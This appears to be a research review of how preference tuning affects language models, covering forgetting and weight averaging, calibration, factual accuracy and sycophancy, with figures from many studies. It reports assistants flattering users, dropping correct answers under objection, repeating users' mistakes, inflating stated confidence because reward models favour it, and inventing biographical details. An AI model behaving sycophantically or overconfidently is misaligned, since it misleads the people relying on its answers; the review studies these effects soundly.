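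Lin and colleagues then compared ways to limit the damage: stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, training only a small add-on to the weights (LoRA), and penalizing changes in the model's outputs. Each method reduced forgetting but also reduced the reward. To compare such methods, researchers plot reward against benchmark score, with one point for each setting. The points that no other point beats on both axes form the reward-forgetting frontier.

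### Weight averaging

The method with the best frontier was also the simplest. Weight averaging takes the model before RLHF and the model after it, and mixes their weights one by one:

θ = (1 − a) · θ_before + a · θ_after

Averaging gives the SFT model at a = 0 and the RLHF model at a = 1, and values in between need no further training. In nearly all settings, averaging preserved more of the other skills at a given reward than the competing methods did. For PPO, it gave a much better trade-off between reward and other skills than KL penalty weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2.

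Averaging even beat Ouyang and colleagues' remedy, replaying pretraining text, on common sense and translation, though not on reading. Lin and colleagues replayed up to 1.6 billion tokens, four times the size of the RLHF data but about 0.13% of what OpenLLaMA had trained on. They suspect that such a small sample underrepresents many skills.

A point between the two models can be a good compromise because each model is near a different peak. RLHF has pushed the reward close to its peak, so the reward is nearly flat around θ_after. Pretraining has pushed performance on other skills close to its peak, so that performance is nearly flat around θ_before. If both curves are parabolas along the line between the models, a mixture with weight a on θ_after has a fraction 2a − a² of the reward gain and a fraction a² of the loss in other skills. At a = 0.5, that is 75% of the gain and 25% of the loss.

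Lin and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on a one-layer classifier. In their analysis, each of two models relies on n weak clues, any of which may fail, and the models share m of them. When the two tasks are similar, the averaged model is as accurate as one with 2n²/(n + m) clues. Averaging therefore doubles the effective number of clues if the models share none, and doesn't help if they share all. When the tasks have nothing in common, averaging brings no such gain.

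This suggests that averaging should help most in a network's early layers, which handle basic features of language that every task uses. The team tested this by averaging only the first 8 of OpenLLaMA's 26 layers and leaving the rest as they were after RLHF. Both the reward and the other skills improved.

They turned this into a method by splitting the network into three blocks of layers, each with its own mixing share. The average share stays fixed, and a short optimization chooses the block shares that make high-reward answers most likely. The method needs no data from the skills it is meant to protect. It consistently had a better frontier than a single share for all layers, but six or nine blocks did slightly worse than three, probably because of overfitting.

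On Zephyr-7B-β, an open model tuned with DPO, layer-wise averaging raised the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9, the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and the model's win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%. These gains are small, but because all three scores rose together, the released model was not on the frontier.

Lin and colleagues recommend a = 0.2, which they say reduces forgetting without lowering reward. Under their formula, this would give the RLHF model only a fifth of the weight, which is hard to reconcile with no loss of reward. The 0.2 may instead be the weight on the model before RLHF.

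### Merging during training

In Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, the mixing happens at every training step instead of once at the end. If Δ is the ordinary update, the new weights are

θ_new = θ + (1 − α) · F(Δ) + α · F(θ_SFT − θ_base)

where F keeps some of the entries, in one version a random selection, and sets the rest to zero. Each step therefore adds a little more of the change that turned the base model into the SFT model.

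The team tuned three models with DPO and averaged their scores over seven categories of skill, including mathematics, coding, reading and general knowledge:

| Model | SFT | DPO | DPO, then weight averaging | DPO with online merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion parameters | 41.8 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 42.3 |
| Qwen1.5, 7 billion | 57.3 | 58.4 | 58.2 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 57.7 | 58.0 | 56.8 | 59.3 |

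Ordinary DPO did not lower the average score for any model, but it did lower scores in some individual categories. For example, the smallest model's score for calling software functions fell from 70.8 to 67.5. Because the models had forgotten so little, weight averaging at the end brought almost no benefit, and it made the GPT-4 judge prefer the Qwen models' answers less often. Its advantage in the experiments of Lin and colleagues may therefore depend on how much the tuned model has forgotten.

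The problem returned when Lu and colleagues strengthened the optimization by lowering DPO's penalty weight. Below 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score fell. At 0.001, its score on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench also fell, to 6.25, below the SFT model's 6.97. Online merging limited both losses.

### Reading a frontier

Lu and colleagues also tried seven merging weights on a small Qwen model, which is enough for a worked example. The MT-Bench grade, on a scale of 1 to 10, takes the place of the reward here. The three settings with the lowest grades are off the frontier, because another setting beats each of them on both measures. These four remain:

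| MT-Bench grade | Benchmark average | Points lost per 0.1 of grade gained |
|---|---|---|
| 4.66 | 41.8 | |
| 4.76 | 41.6 | 0.2 |
| 4.79 | 40.1 | 5.0 |
| 4.85 | 39.2 | 1.5 |

Moving from the first row to the second raises the grade by 0.1 and lowers the other score by 0.2 points. Moving from the second row to the last raises the grade by a further 0.09 but lowers the other score by 2.4 points. On these figures, a developer who gives the two scores even roughly equal weight would stop at the second row.

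The large benchmark loss per point of MT-Bench gain in the third row mostly reflects noise. Lu and colleagues put the standard deviation of an MT-Bench grade at about 0.05, so a gain of 0.03 could easily be zero. Even the 0.09 gap between the second and last rows is little more than one standard deviation of a difference between two grades. The model may therefore have lost 2.4 benchmark points without improving on MT-Bench.

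A frontier also shows only the best of the settings tried. In the team's main experiment, the 1.8-billion-parameter model reached a grade of 4.83 with a benchmark average of 42.3, well above the line through these four points.

### Do newer models still forget?

Average accuracy can hide a lot of forgetting. If accuracy drops from 80% to 70%, the model may have lost correct answers on 10% of the questions and gained none, or lost them on 30% and gained them on 20%. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore counted the individual questions that a model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it. They tested almost 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 public benchmarks.

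They also subtracted an estimate of the losses due to lucky guesses. On a test with four options, a model that gets 20% of the questions wrong has probably guessed another 6.7% correctly, and it will get some of those wrong the next time.

Instruction tuning, which turns a base model into a chat model, caused low to moderate forgetting in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Performance fell most on questions about culture and general knowledge, but improved substantially in mathematics. Larger models forgot less. Harmon and colleagues conclude that common training recipes cause much less forgetting than earlier research on sequential training had suggested.

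Their counts may still be too high, because the models sampled their answers at random. If a model gets a question right 80% of the time and is tested once before training and once after, it will go from right to wrong 16% of the time, even if its ability hasn't changed. The correction for guessing removes few of these false losses. The instruction-tuned models had also gone through several kinds of training, so the study does not isolate the effect of preference tuning.

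Some of the apparent forgetting was a change in answer format. A few models wrote out a numerical answer when the test required the letter of an option, or buried the answer in computer code. Weight averaging did not reliably help here either. Mixing in even a little of the base model lowered the scores of two of three models.

### Steady loss, sudden loss and recovery

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, traced the curve in more detail, using eight random seeds and five checkpoints for each. He tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 549 pairs of answers about company filings, using DPO with an extra term that kept the preferred answers likely. He tested three narrow skills on 160 questions each. Accuracy barely changed at extracting details from a filing (97.5% to 97.0%), but it fell from 98.8% to 95.2% at writing a structured request to a software tool and from 93.8%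 to 63.6% at sorting questions into five categories.

The sorting task did not decline steadily. Yuan measured progress by the margin, which tracks how far training has widened the gap in probability between preferred and rejected answers:

| Margin | Correct category | Wrong category | Invented category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 85.2% | 14.8% | 0.1% |
| 1.1 | 81.6% | 17.7% | 0.7% |
| 3.1 | 58.7% | 21.7% | 19.6% |
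| 5.1 | 62.6% | 24.1% | 13.3% |
| 6.7 | 63.6% | 25.8% | 10.6% |

The total combines two kinds of error that changed differently. The model chose wrong categories increasingly often throughout, while invented categories, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", appeared suddenly and then became less common. That decrease accounts for all of the apparent recovery in the total. No checkpoint lies between margins of 1.1 and 3.1, so the data cannot distinguish a jump from a steep slope.

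Scoring contributed to the differences between tasks. The log-probability of the correct answer fell by similar amounts for the tool requests and the sorting task (1.04 and 1.47 nats per token), but accuracy fell by 3.5 points on the tool requests and 30 on sorting. As with the all-or-nothing scores that Schaeffer and colleagues criticized, a modest difference in probability became a large difference in pass rate. Under strict scoring, extraction accuracy would also have fallen to 62% at a margin of 3, because the model had begun writing "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Accepting both forms gave 99%.

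The experiment used a small model, synthetic preferences and very narrow tests, so the size of the losses is weak evidence about commercial chatbots. But it does show that a term protecting the preferred answers can fail to protect other skills.

Other studies found different patterns. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model scored 7.20 on its second replies in MT-Bench conversations before alignment. The score rose to 7.48 at an alignment strength of 0.5, then fell to 7.39, 7.21 and 7.06 at strengths of 1, 1.5 and 2. The score for first replies stayed well above its starting level throughout, so testing only first replies would have missed the decline.

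When Lin and colleagues trained with PPO at KL penalty weights below 0.05, the model suddenly began refusing to answer or breaking off in mid-sentence, and the reward dropped. This happened across more than 20 runs. The cause seems to be instability in training, since the ideal policy changes smoothly with the penalty weight.

### What a series of checkpoints cannot separate

Within one run, the number of steps, the reward and the KL divergence usually rise together, so a falling translation score could come from optimizing for the reward, drifting from the reference policy, or making many updates on a narrow set of prompts. A control run of the same length with randomly shuffled preference labels would help, because it would keep the updates but remove the consistent preference. Lu and colleagues varied the penalty weight at a fixed number of steps, which separates the number of steps from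 the strength of the penalty but still lets reward and KL move together.

Successive checkpoints are also not independent trials, because each starts from the previous one's weights. If an unlucky batch damages a skill early on, every later checkpoint may show the damage, so five low scores in a row may amount to one piece of evidence. Yuan's 40 checkpoints come from eight independent runs, whose final accuracy on the sorting task ranged from 49% to 77%. All eight runs share the same starting model and preference data, so the differences between them reflect only randomness in training. More seeds would not show whether another dataset would damage the same skills.

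## Comparing models before and after tuning: calibration and factual accuracy

Most studies of calibration and factual accuracy test a model only once before tuning and once after, because testing many checkpoints takes a lot of computing and outside researchers often have access to only the starting model and the finished one.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure of how far a model's confidence differs from its accuracy is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence and compute

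ECE = sum over bins m of (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with 90% confidence and 400 with 60%, and is right on 80% of the first group and 60% of the second. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has an ECE of zero. Many studies therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where random guessing would give 0.5.

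*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of confidence. Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. On a multiple-choice question, it is the probability of the chosen letter divided by the total probability of all the letters offered. Stated confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is, such as "80%". Models also signal confidence by hedging, refusing to answer or changing an answer when a user objects. A model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, and most users see only the text.

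### How tuning sharpens confidence

Pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities, because a text predictor minimizes its loss by matching the frequencies in the data. Preference tuning optimizes for reward instead, and under the ideal policy the odds of one answer over another grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards.

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The model gives its top answer a probability of 0.6, and on questions like this one it is right 60% of the time. The reward model scores the top answer 1 point higher than the other, whether or not it is correct. At a tilt strength of 2, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × e² = 11.1, which is a probability of 0.92. The top answer is still the same, so accuracy does not change:

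| Tilt strength | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 60% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 60% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 60% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 60% | 0.39 |

Calibration error rises quickly and then levels off, because confidence cannot exceed 1. At 60% accuracy, overconfidence can produce an error of at most 0.40. A model already near this ceiling will look stable under further tuning.

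The damage depends on the reward being unrelated to correctness. If the reward model instead gave the correct answer 1 extra point on every question, the same tilt of 2 would always make the correct answer the most likely one, with an average confidence of 0.88, so the model would be underconfident by 0.12.

### Evidence from released models

The best-known early evidence is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which plotted the model's calibration before and after tuning. The model was well calibrated after pretraining but not after tuning. The comparison covers only the untuned model and one tuning strength.

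Later that year, *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) compared tuned models of several sizes with their pretrained versions. Every tuned model had a higher ECE. The largest tuned models were at least about as accurate as their pretrained versions, but still less well calibrated. Large pretrained models were much better calibrated when the prompt included solved examples, whereas tuned models performed about the same with or without them.

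In these comparisons, "tuned" covers both SFT and preference tuning, which may not do equal harm. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) measured their effects separately. Instruction tuning, a form of SFT, worsened calibration, and the damage grew with longer training. RLHF did not significantly raise ECE further in a model that had already had three epochs of instruction tuning, even when RLHF continued for extra epochs. This may be partly because instruction tuning had already made the model very confident, leaving little room for ECE to rise. Few other studies have measured calibration at more than one strength of preference tuning.

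Researchers seem to have tracked calibration over the course of training mainly for reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026), average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), confidence became steadily worse at separating right answers from wrong ones as accuracy rose. In both, a program checked each answer against a known solution, so the reward was not a learned model of human preferences.

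### Reward models favour high stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that the reward model leads tuned models to write "Confidence: 9" more often, which sharper probabilities do not explain. They first asked two tuned models, one trained with PPO and one with DPO, to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The tuned models chose mostly high scores, while the SFT models they came from used more of the scale.

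The team then took pairs of answers from a public benchmark for reward models and added a random confidence score to each answer. When two copies of the same answer differed only in their scores, one from 7 to 10 and the other from 0 to 3, the reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, whether people had preferred or rejected the original answer. When the rejected answer in a pair had the high score and the preferred answer had the low one, the reward models picked the rejected answer much more often than before. By the covariance formula, tuning at any strength should therefore raise stated confidence, provided that the answers being scored include statements of confidence.

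Leng and colleagues describe ordinary PPO as worsening calibration, but their results are mixed. When Llama3-8B answered without reasoning first, its expected calibration error (ECE) was lower after PPO on four of six datasets. On each of those four, accuracy rose by more than ECE fell, so ECE may have fallen because the model became more accurate without becoming less confident. For Mistral-7B, ECE rose on five of the six datasets, but never by more than 0.02.

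The prompts in that PPO run did not ask for a confidence score, so the reward model had little chance to reward a high one. In another run, the team added such a request to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model. After this run, Llama3-8B's ECE was higher than the SFT model's on five of the six datasets. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it was 0.55, against 0.46 for the SFT model and 0.43 after ordinary PPO. On the science dataset SciQ, the AUROC fell from 0.61 for the SFT model to 0.50, so the tuned model's stated confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. These comparisons support the explanation better than the ordinary PPO results, though each run tested only one optimization strength.

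### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers people chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during PPO. The program removes the confidence statement, scores the bare answer as r, and uses

adjusted reward = r + 2 · (r − running average) · (s − 0.5)

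where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8 if the model said 90% and loses 0.8 if it said 10%. For an answer 1 point below average, the signs reverse.

On common-sense questions, Llama3-8B's ECE was 0.17 after ordinary PPO, 0.12 with the retrained reward model and 0.05 with the adjusted reward. Accuracy stayed at 76% to 77%, and the MT-Bench grades were 8.00, 8.05 and 7.87. The AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.58 in all three cases, so the corrected models were no better at recognizing which of their answers were wrong. They mostly learned a more suitable general level of confidence. The adjusted reward also teaches a model to be confident when the reward model scores its answer highly, but a high score indicates a correct answer only if the reward model can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

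*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses preference tuning itself to improve calibration. It builds pairs of long answers that make the same claims and differ only in the confidence attached to them. The preferred answer expresses less confidence in false claims and more in true ones. DPO then trains the model on these pairs. Because the claims are identical, the model can reduce its loss only by changing the confidence it expresses.

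### Repair after tuning

Developers who have only the finished model need a different way to restore calibration. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, one tuned with RLHF and three with DPO. They attribute the poor calibration to what they call preference collapse, in which tuned models favour one of two answers more strongly than people do. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, so the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter.

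Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, trains the tuned model on 3,000 multiple-choice questions with their correct answers. They compared it with temperature scaling, a standard method that divides the model's log-probabilities by a constant T chosen on held-out questions. These are the results on 2,000 new questions from the same sources:

| Model | ECE after tuning | ECE with temperature scaling | ECE with fine-tuning | Accuracy, before and after fine-tuning |
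|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62% and 64% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43% and 45% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62% and 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63% and 65% |

The example with two answers suggests why a single temperature falls short. Tilting adds a constant to the log-odds, while temperature scaling divides them. Setting T = 5.9 returns the confidence of 0.92 to its original 0.6. But if the model had started at 0.9 on another question with the same reward gap, the same temperature would give 0.67 instead of 0.9. Fine-tuning can treat the two questions differently. On a dataset outside the training sources, though, temperature scaling did at least as well as fine-tuning for two of the four models.

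Xiao and colleagues also argue that a model can be recalibrated without losing accuracy only if its accuracy is below a critical level, the highest that a model of its kind can reach with perfect calibration. Above that level, some calibration error is unavoidable. When they trained the models harder, on the text of the questions as well as the answers, the Llama model's accuracy rose to 83%, but its ECE was 0.09 even with an added penalty for miscalibration. Training on the calibration penalty alone gave an ECE near zero but an accuracy of 25%, the same as guessing among four options.

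These figures overstate the usual damage, because Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose poorly calibrated models. They left out Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B because it was already decently calibrated. They tested one tuning strength per model, so the differences between the four models may come from the data, the method or the strength. They also tested only multiple-choice questions and left free-form answers to future work.

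### SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO on the same data

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) make the cleanest comparison of training methods in *Know When You're Wrong*. They trained three copies of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on the same questions for 1,600 steps each. They trained the first with SFT on correct answers. They trained the second with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several sampled answers to a question and reinforces the better ones. Correct answers received a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0. They trained the third with DPO, using the correct answer as the preferred one. The rejected answer was a randomly chosen wrong option for multiple-choice and classification questions, and an empty string for open-ended questions.

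Across seven tasks, the average ECE was 0.163 before training, 0.034 after SFT, 0.135 after GRPO and 0.117 after DPO. GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE from its level before training, although the paper's summary says they degraded the reliability of confidence. Only the DPO model's AUROC got worse, falling from 0.806 to 0.785. Much of that drop came from school mathematics problems, where the empty rejected answers gave the model no examples of wrong reasoning.

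Averages over the four multiple-choice and classification tasks show what happened to confidence:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 82.0% | 98.5% | 0.165 |
| After SFT | 88.7% | 88.2% | 0.022 |
| After GRPO | 85.5% | 99.4% | 0.139 |
| After DPO | 87.5% | 99.4% | 0.120 |

Qwen3-4B had been trained with reinforcement learning before the experiment, and its confidence was already near the maximum. GRPO and DPO raised it slightly, and ECE fell only because accuracy rose. The experiment therefore cannot show how much either method would damage a calibrated model. It does show that SFT on the right kind of data corrects overconfidence, while GRPO and DPO do not.

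This seems to contradict the 2023 finding that instruction tuning harms calibration. The results probably differ because of the training data. Xie and colleagues trained on the same kinds of questions they tested, with correct labels, so a model that matched the frequencies in its training data also matched the true ones. General instruction data contain few such questions, and the 2023 study found that synthetic data with an unrepresentative mix did the most harm.

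Poor calibration also makes a model's confidence less useful for deciding when to look up information. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents only when the model's confidence in its answer is below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because nearly every answer had a confidence close to 0 or 1. With the SFT version, the share ranged from under 2% to over 83%. At a threshold of 0.7, the system using the SFT version looked up documents for 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain available from looking up all of them.

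### Does calibration suffer because nobody measures it?

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that training degrades calibration because developers optimize the metrics they measure, and calibration is not one of them. They found that the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, contain dozens of benchmark scores but no calibration results. Measuring calibration on most of these benchmarks would require only adding a confidence score for each answer.

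They also point to a scoring rule that rewards overconfidence. Most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average by guessing and nothing by admitting uncertainty. If a wrong answer lost a quarter of a point, guessing would score 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.125 on average, which is worse than the zero for "I don't know".

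Their position paper reports no experiments or tuning strengths. The missing scores show that companies do not publish calibration results, but not that they never check. Neglect also does not explain why the change was for the worse, since an unmeasured quality could just as well improve. The reward models' preference for confident statements and the sharpening of probabilities explain that.

### Truthfulness and other traits in four small models

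A model can also change how often it is wrong, whatever its confidence. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured truthfulness and four other traits in Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested each model before any tuning, after SFT, and after either PPO or DPO. All the training used a public dataset in which people compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Averaged over the models and the two methods, the changes from the pretrained model were:

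| Trait | Test | Relative change | Stage responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Accuracy on 817 TruthfulQA questions | 25% lower | Mostly SFT |
| Stereotypes | Agreement with 1,152 biased statements | 150% higher | Mostly SFT |
| Privacy | Revealing details the user asked to keep private | 12% higher | Mostly PPO or DPO |
| Ethics | Failure to recognize 983 immoral acts | 31% lower | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
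| Toxicity | Highest toxicity score among five continuations | Negligible | Small rise, then small fall |

The two tuning stages changed toxicity in opposite directions. SFT raised it slightly because it imitates the answers people preferred, 5.7% of which were highly toxic. PPO and DPO then brought it back down because they learn from the contrast between those answers and the rejected ones, 8.6% of which were highly toxic. Comparing only the first and last models would therefore have shown no effect.

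Li and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness makes a model more inclined to agree with users, which would explain the stereotype result. The privacy result may have a similar cause, since the model is given a secret and then asked for it. The traits that got worse are ones where complying with the user is incorrect.

The study has three stages but tests only one strength of PPO and one of DPO, so it shows the effect of adding a stage but not of optimizing more within the same stage. Its title therefore overstates what the design can show. TruthfulQA is also a narrow measure of accuracy, and the models were small even by 2024 standards.

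### More claims or worse claims?

DPO tends to lengthen answers, as the experiments with simulated judges found. A longer answer can contain more errors because the model is less accurate or simply because it says more, and an error count alone can't distinguish the two. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports enough detail to separate them.

They started from the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 2, gave it SFT on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers, and then applied DPO with the SFT model itself judging which answers were better. An automatic checker split each answer into individual claims and looked for evidence for each one. There were three tests: 183 biographies, 241 factual requests from a general instruction benchmark called Alpaca Eval, and 141 knowledge-heavy questions from a dataset called FAVA. The shares below divide the average number of wrong claims by the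 average total:

| Test | Claims per answer, SFT and DPO | Wrong claims, SFT and DPO | Share wrong, SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47.9 and 59.6 | 26.8 and 35.0 | 56% and 59% |
| Alpaca Eval factual requests | 45.7 and 57.5 | 29.0 and 34.6 | 63% and 60% |
| FAVA questions | 47.0 and 54.9 | 25.8 and 26.8 | 55% and 49% |

DPO raised the number of wrong claims on all three tests, but the share of claims that were wrong rose only for biographies. About 6.5 of the 8.2 extra errors in biographies came from making more claims and 1.7 from the higher error rate, since the longer biographies would have had about 33.4 wrong claims if the error rate had stayed at 56%. On the other two tests, the added claims were more accurate than the old ones.

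The paper's own score takes the share of correct claims in each answer and averages those shares, so long answers count no more than short ones. It fell from 44.7 to 42.3 for biographies and from 54.4 to 52.9 on FAVA, and rose from 38.6 to 41.6 on the Alpaca Eval requests. The two ways of averaging therefore give different results for FAVA, and a difference of one or two points is weak evidence.

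SFT did more harm than DPO here too. The pretrained model, prompted with five example biographies, scored 53.1. SFT lowered the score to 44.7, and DPO lowered it by another 2.4 points. A reader who saw only the pretrained and final models would attribute the whole drop of almost 11 points to DPO.

The errors are concentrated in subjects the model has little information about. When asked about the life of Marianne McAndrew, a rarely mentioned actress, the DPO model wrote a detailed account with many false statements, while the SFT model wrote a shorter one. Both were mostly right about a well-known actor. A preference for detail is harmless when the model has the details, but it rewards making them up when the model doesn't.

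### Preference tuning that improves accuracy

Preference tuning can also reduce errors if the preferences favour accuracy. Lin and colleagues built extra training pairs for factual requests, in which the preferred answer had the higher share of verified claims. With these pairs alone, DPO cut wrong claims from 26.8 to 23.9 per biography and from 25.8 to 15.9 per FAVA answer, but the model lost to the ordinary DPO model in 59% of comparisons on Alpaca Eval. Combining these pairs with the ordinary ones, and using the pretrained model's answers for factual requests during SFT, raised the biography score from 42.3 to 47.9. The resulting model performed about as well as ordinary DPO on Alpaca Eval, winning 51% of comparisons.

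The effect of DPO on factual accuracy also depends on where the preferred answers come from. In a pilot with a 7-billion-parameter model, letting the model consult retrieved documents raised its biography score from 39 to 55. When DPO used these biographies as the preferred answers and the model's unaided ones as the rejected answers, the score without retrieval fell to 23.5, with 35 wrong claims per biography. When both answers in each pair were the model's own unaided attempts, the score rose to 41.6. The likely reason for the drop is that the retrieved biographies contained facts the model did not know, so training taught it to write in their confident, detailed style without teaching it the facts.

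Chaduvula (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, instead corrects the comparisons used for tuning. The method labels each answer as factual or not and reverses the preference in any pair where people chose the less factual one. It also changes the DPO loss to require a wider gap between the answers when only one is factual. Across seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, this lowered the rate of false statements compared with both the starting model and ordinary DPO. For the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on TruthfulQA's single-answer questions rose from 50.0% to 58.5%.

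*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) summarizes two 2025 methods that change the training signal in other ways. Mask-DPO applies DPO sentence by sentence, using labels for which sentences are factual, so that training on a good answer does not reinforce a false statement in it. TruthRL is a form of reinforcement learning that distinguishes three outcomes instead of two, treating an admission of ignorance differently from a wrong answer. Both methods reduced factual errors.

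*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found that models made false statements much more often on three benchmarks after large-scale reinforcement learning, or after training on long chains of reasoning. Most of the errors it examined came from faulty reasoning steps, and the paper suggests that rewarding only the final answer does not penalize these steps.

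## Best-of-n, training checkpoints and released training stages: sycophancy

A model is sycophantic when it gives a wrong answer because the user seems to want it. Researchers have studied sycophancy using best-of-n sampling, checkpoints from reinforcement learning, and the models that developers release after each stage of training. The findings appear to conflict, since some studies attribute sycophancy to preference tuning and others find it fully formed before preference tuning begins. Much of the conflict arises because the studies measure different behaviours.

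### Five behaviours under one name

| Kind | What the user does | What counts as sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Biased feedback | Asks for comments on a text and mentions liking or disliking it | The comments become warmer or harsher to match |
| Bent answers | Asks a question and suggests an answer | The model's accuracy shifts with the suggestion |
| Mimicry | Makes a mistake in passing | The model repeats the mistake without correcting it |
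| Giving way | Objects to a correct answer | The model drops the answer |
| Social flattery | Asks for personal advice | The model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise |

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured the first four kinds in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. To test feedback, they asked for comments on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, first neutrally and then with a remark such as "I really like the argument". GPT-4 judged whether the second set of comments was more positive than the first. The sycophancy score is how often this happened when the user said they liked the text, minus how often it happened when they said they disliked it.

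All five assistants showed every kind of sycophancy. When the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer ("but I'm really not sure"), accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 changed its first answer on 32% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 86%. The mimicry test used prompts that attributed 15 famous poems to the wrong poets and asked for an analysis. The assistants often accepted the user's attribution, even though they could name the right poet when asked directly.

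### What the preference data favour

Sharma and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in a public set of human comparisons that Anthropic had used to train for helpfulness. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of the human choices in new pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model (72%).

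No single feature changed the chance that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest features, but people also favoured truthful answers. These two preferences conflict whenever the user is wrong, so the data alone do not determine whether optimization will increase sycophancy. By the covariance formula, that depends on which of the model's answers the reward model scores highest.

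### Best-of-n with Claude 2's reward model

Sharma and colleagues used the reward model from Claude 2's training to choose among answers from a version of Claude 1.3 tuned only for helpfulness. They drew 32 answers per prompt, and the reward model picked the best of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. The answering model never changes, so any trend in sycophancy comes from how the reward model ranks answers. Even best-of-32 is mild optimization, with a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats from the answering model.

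As n grew, answers bent to suit the user and mimicry became less common. The team then repeated the selection with the same reward model, but began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for honest answers and the assistant agreed. Best-of-n then consistently chose less sycophantic answers. Because the reward model's weights hadn't changed, it could already separate honest answers from pleasing ones better than its ordinary scores did.

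A harsher experiment used 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. The team ranked them by the probability Claude 2 gave each of being true, and prompted Claude 1.3 to argue for them persuasively. They drew 4,096 answers to each, an optimization strength of up to 7.3 nats, and used Claude 2 to check whether the selected answer refuted the misconception.

Selection again reduced sycophancy on average, but about 75% of the answers selected for the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic. An ideal judge, which picks a truthful answer whenever there is one, would have reduced this to about 25%, because for about a quarter of these misconceptions none of the 4,096 answers was truthful. For about half of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model ranked a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one.

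In direct comparisons, the reward model preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a bare "I don't think that's right" 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake to the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Human raters also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The comparisons favored the sycophantic answers, because each was already the best of 4,096 by a related reward model's score. These results are therefore a better guide to strong optimization than to ordinary use.

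### Predicting the direction from the reward

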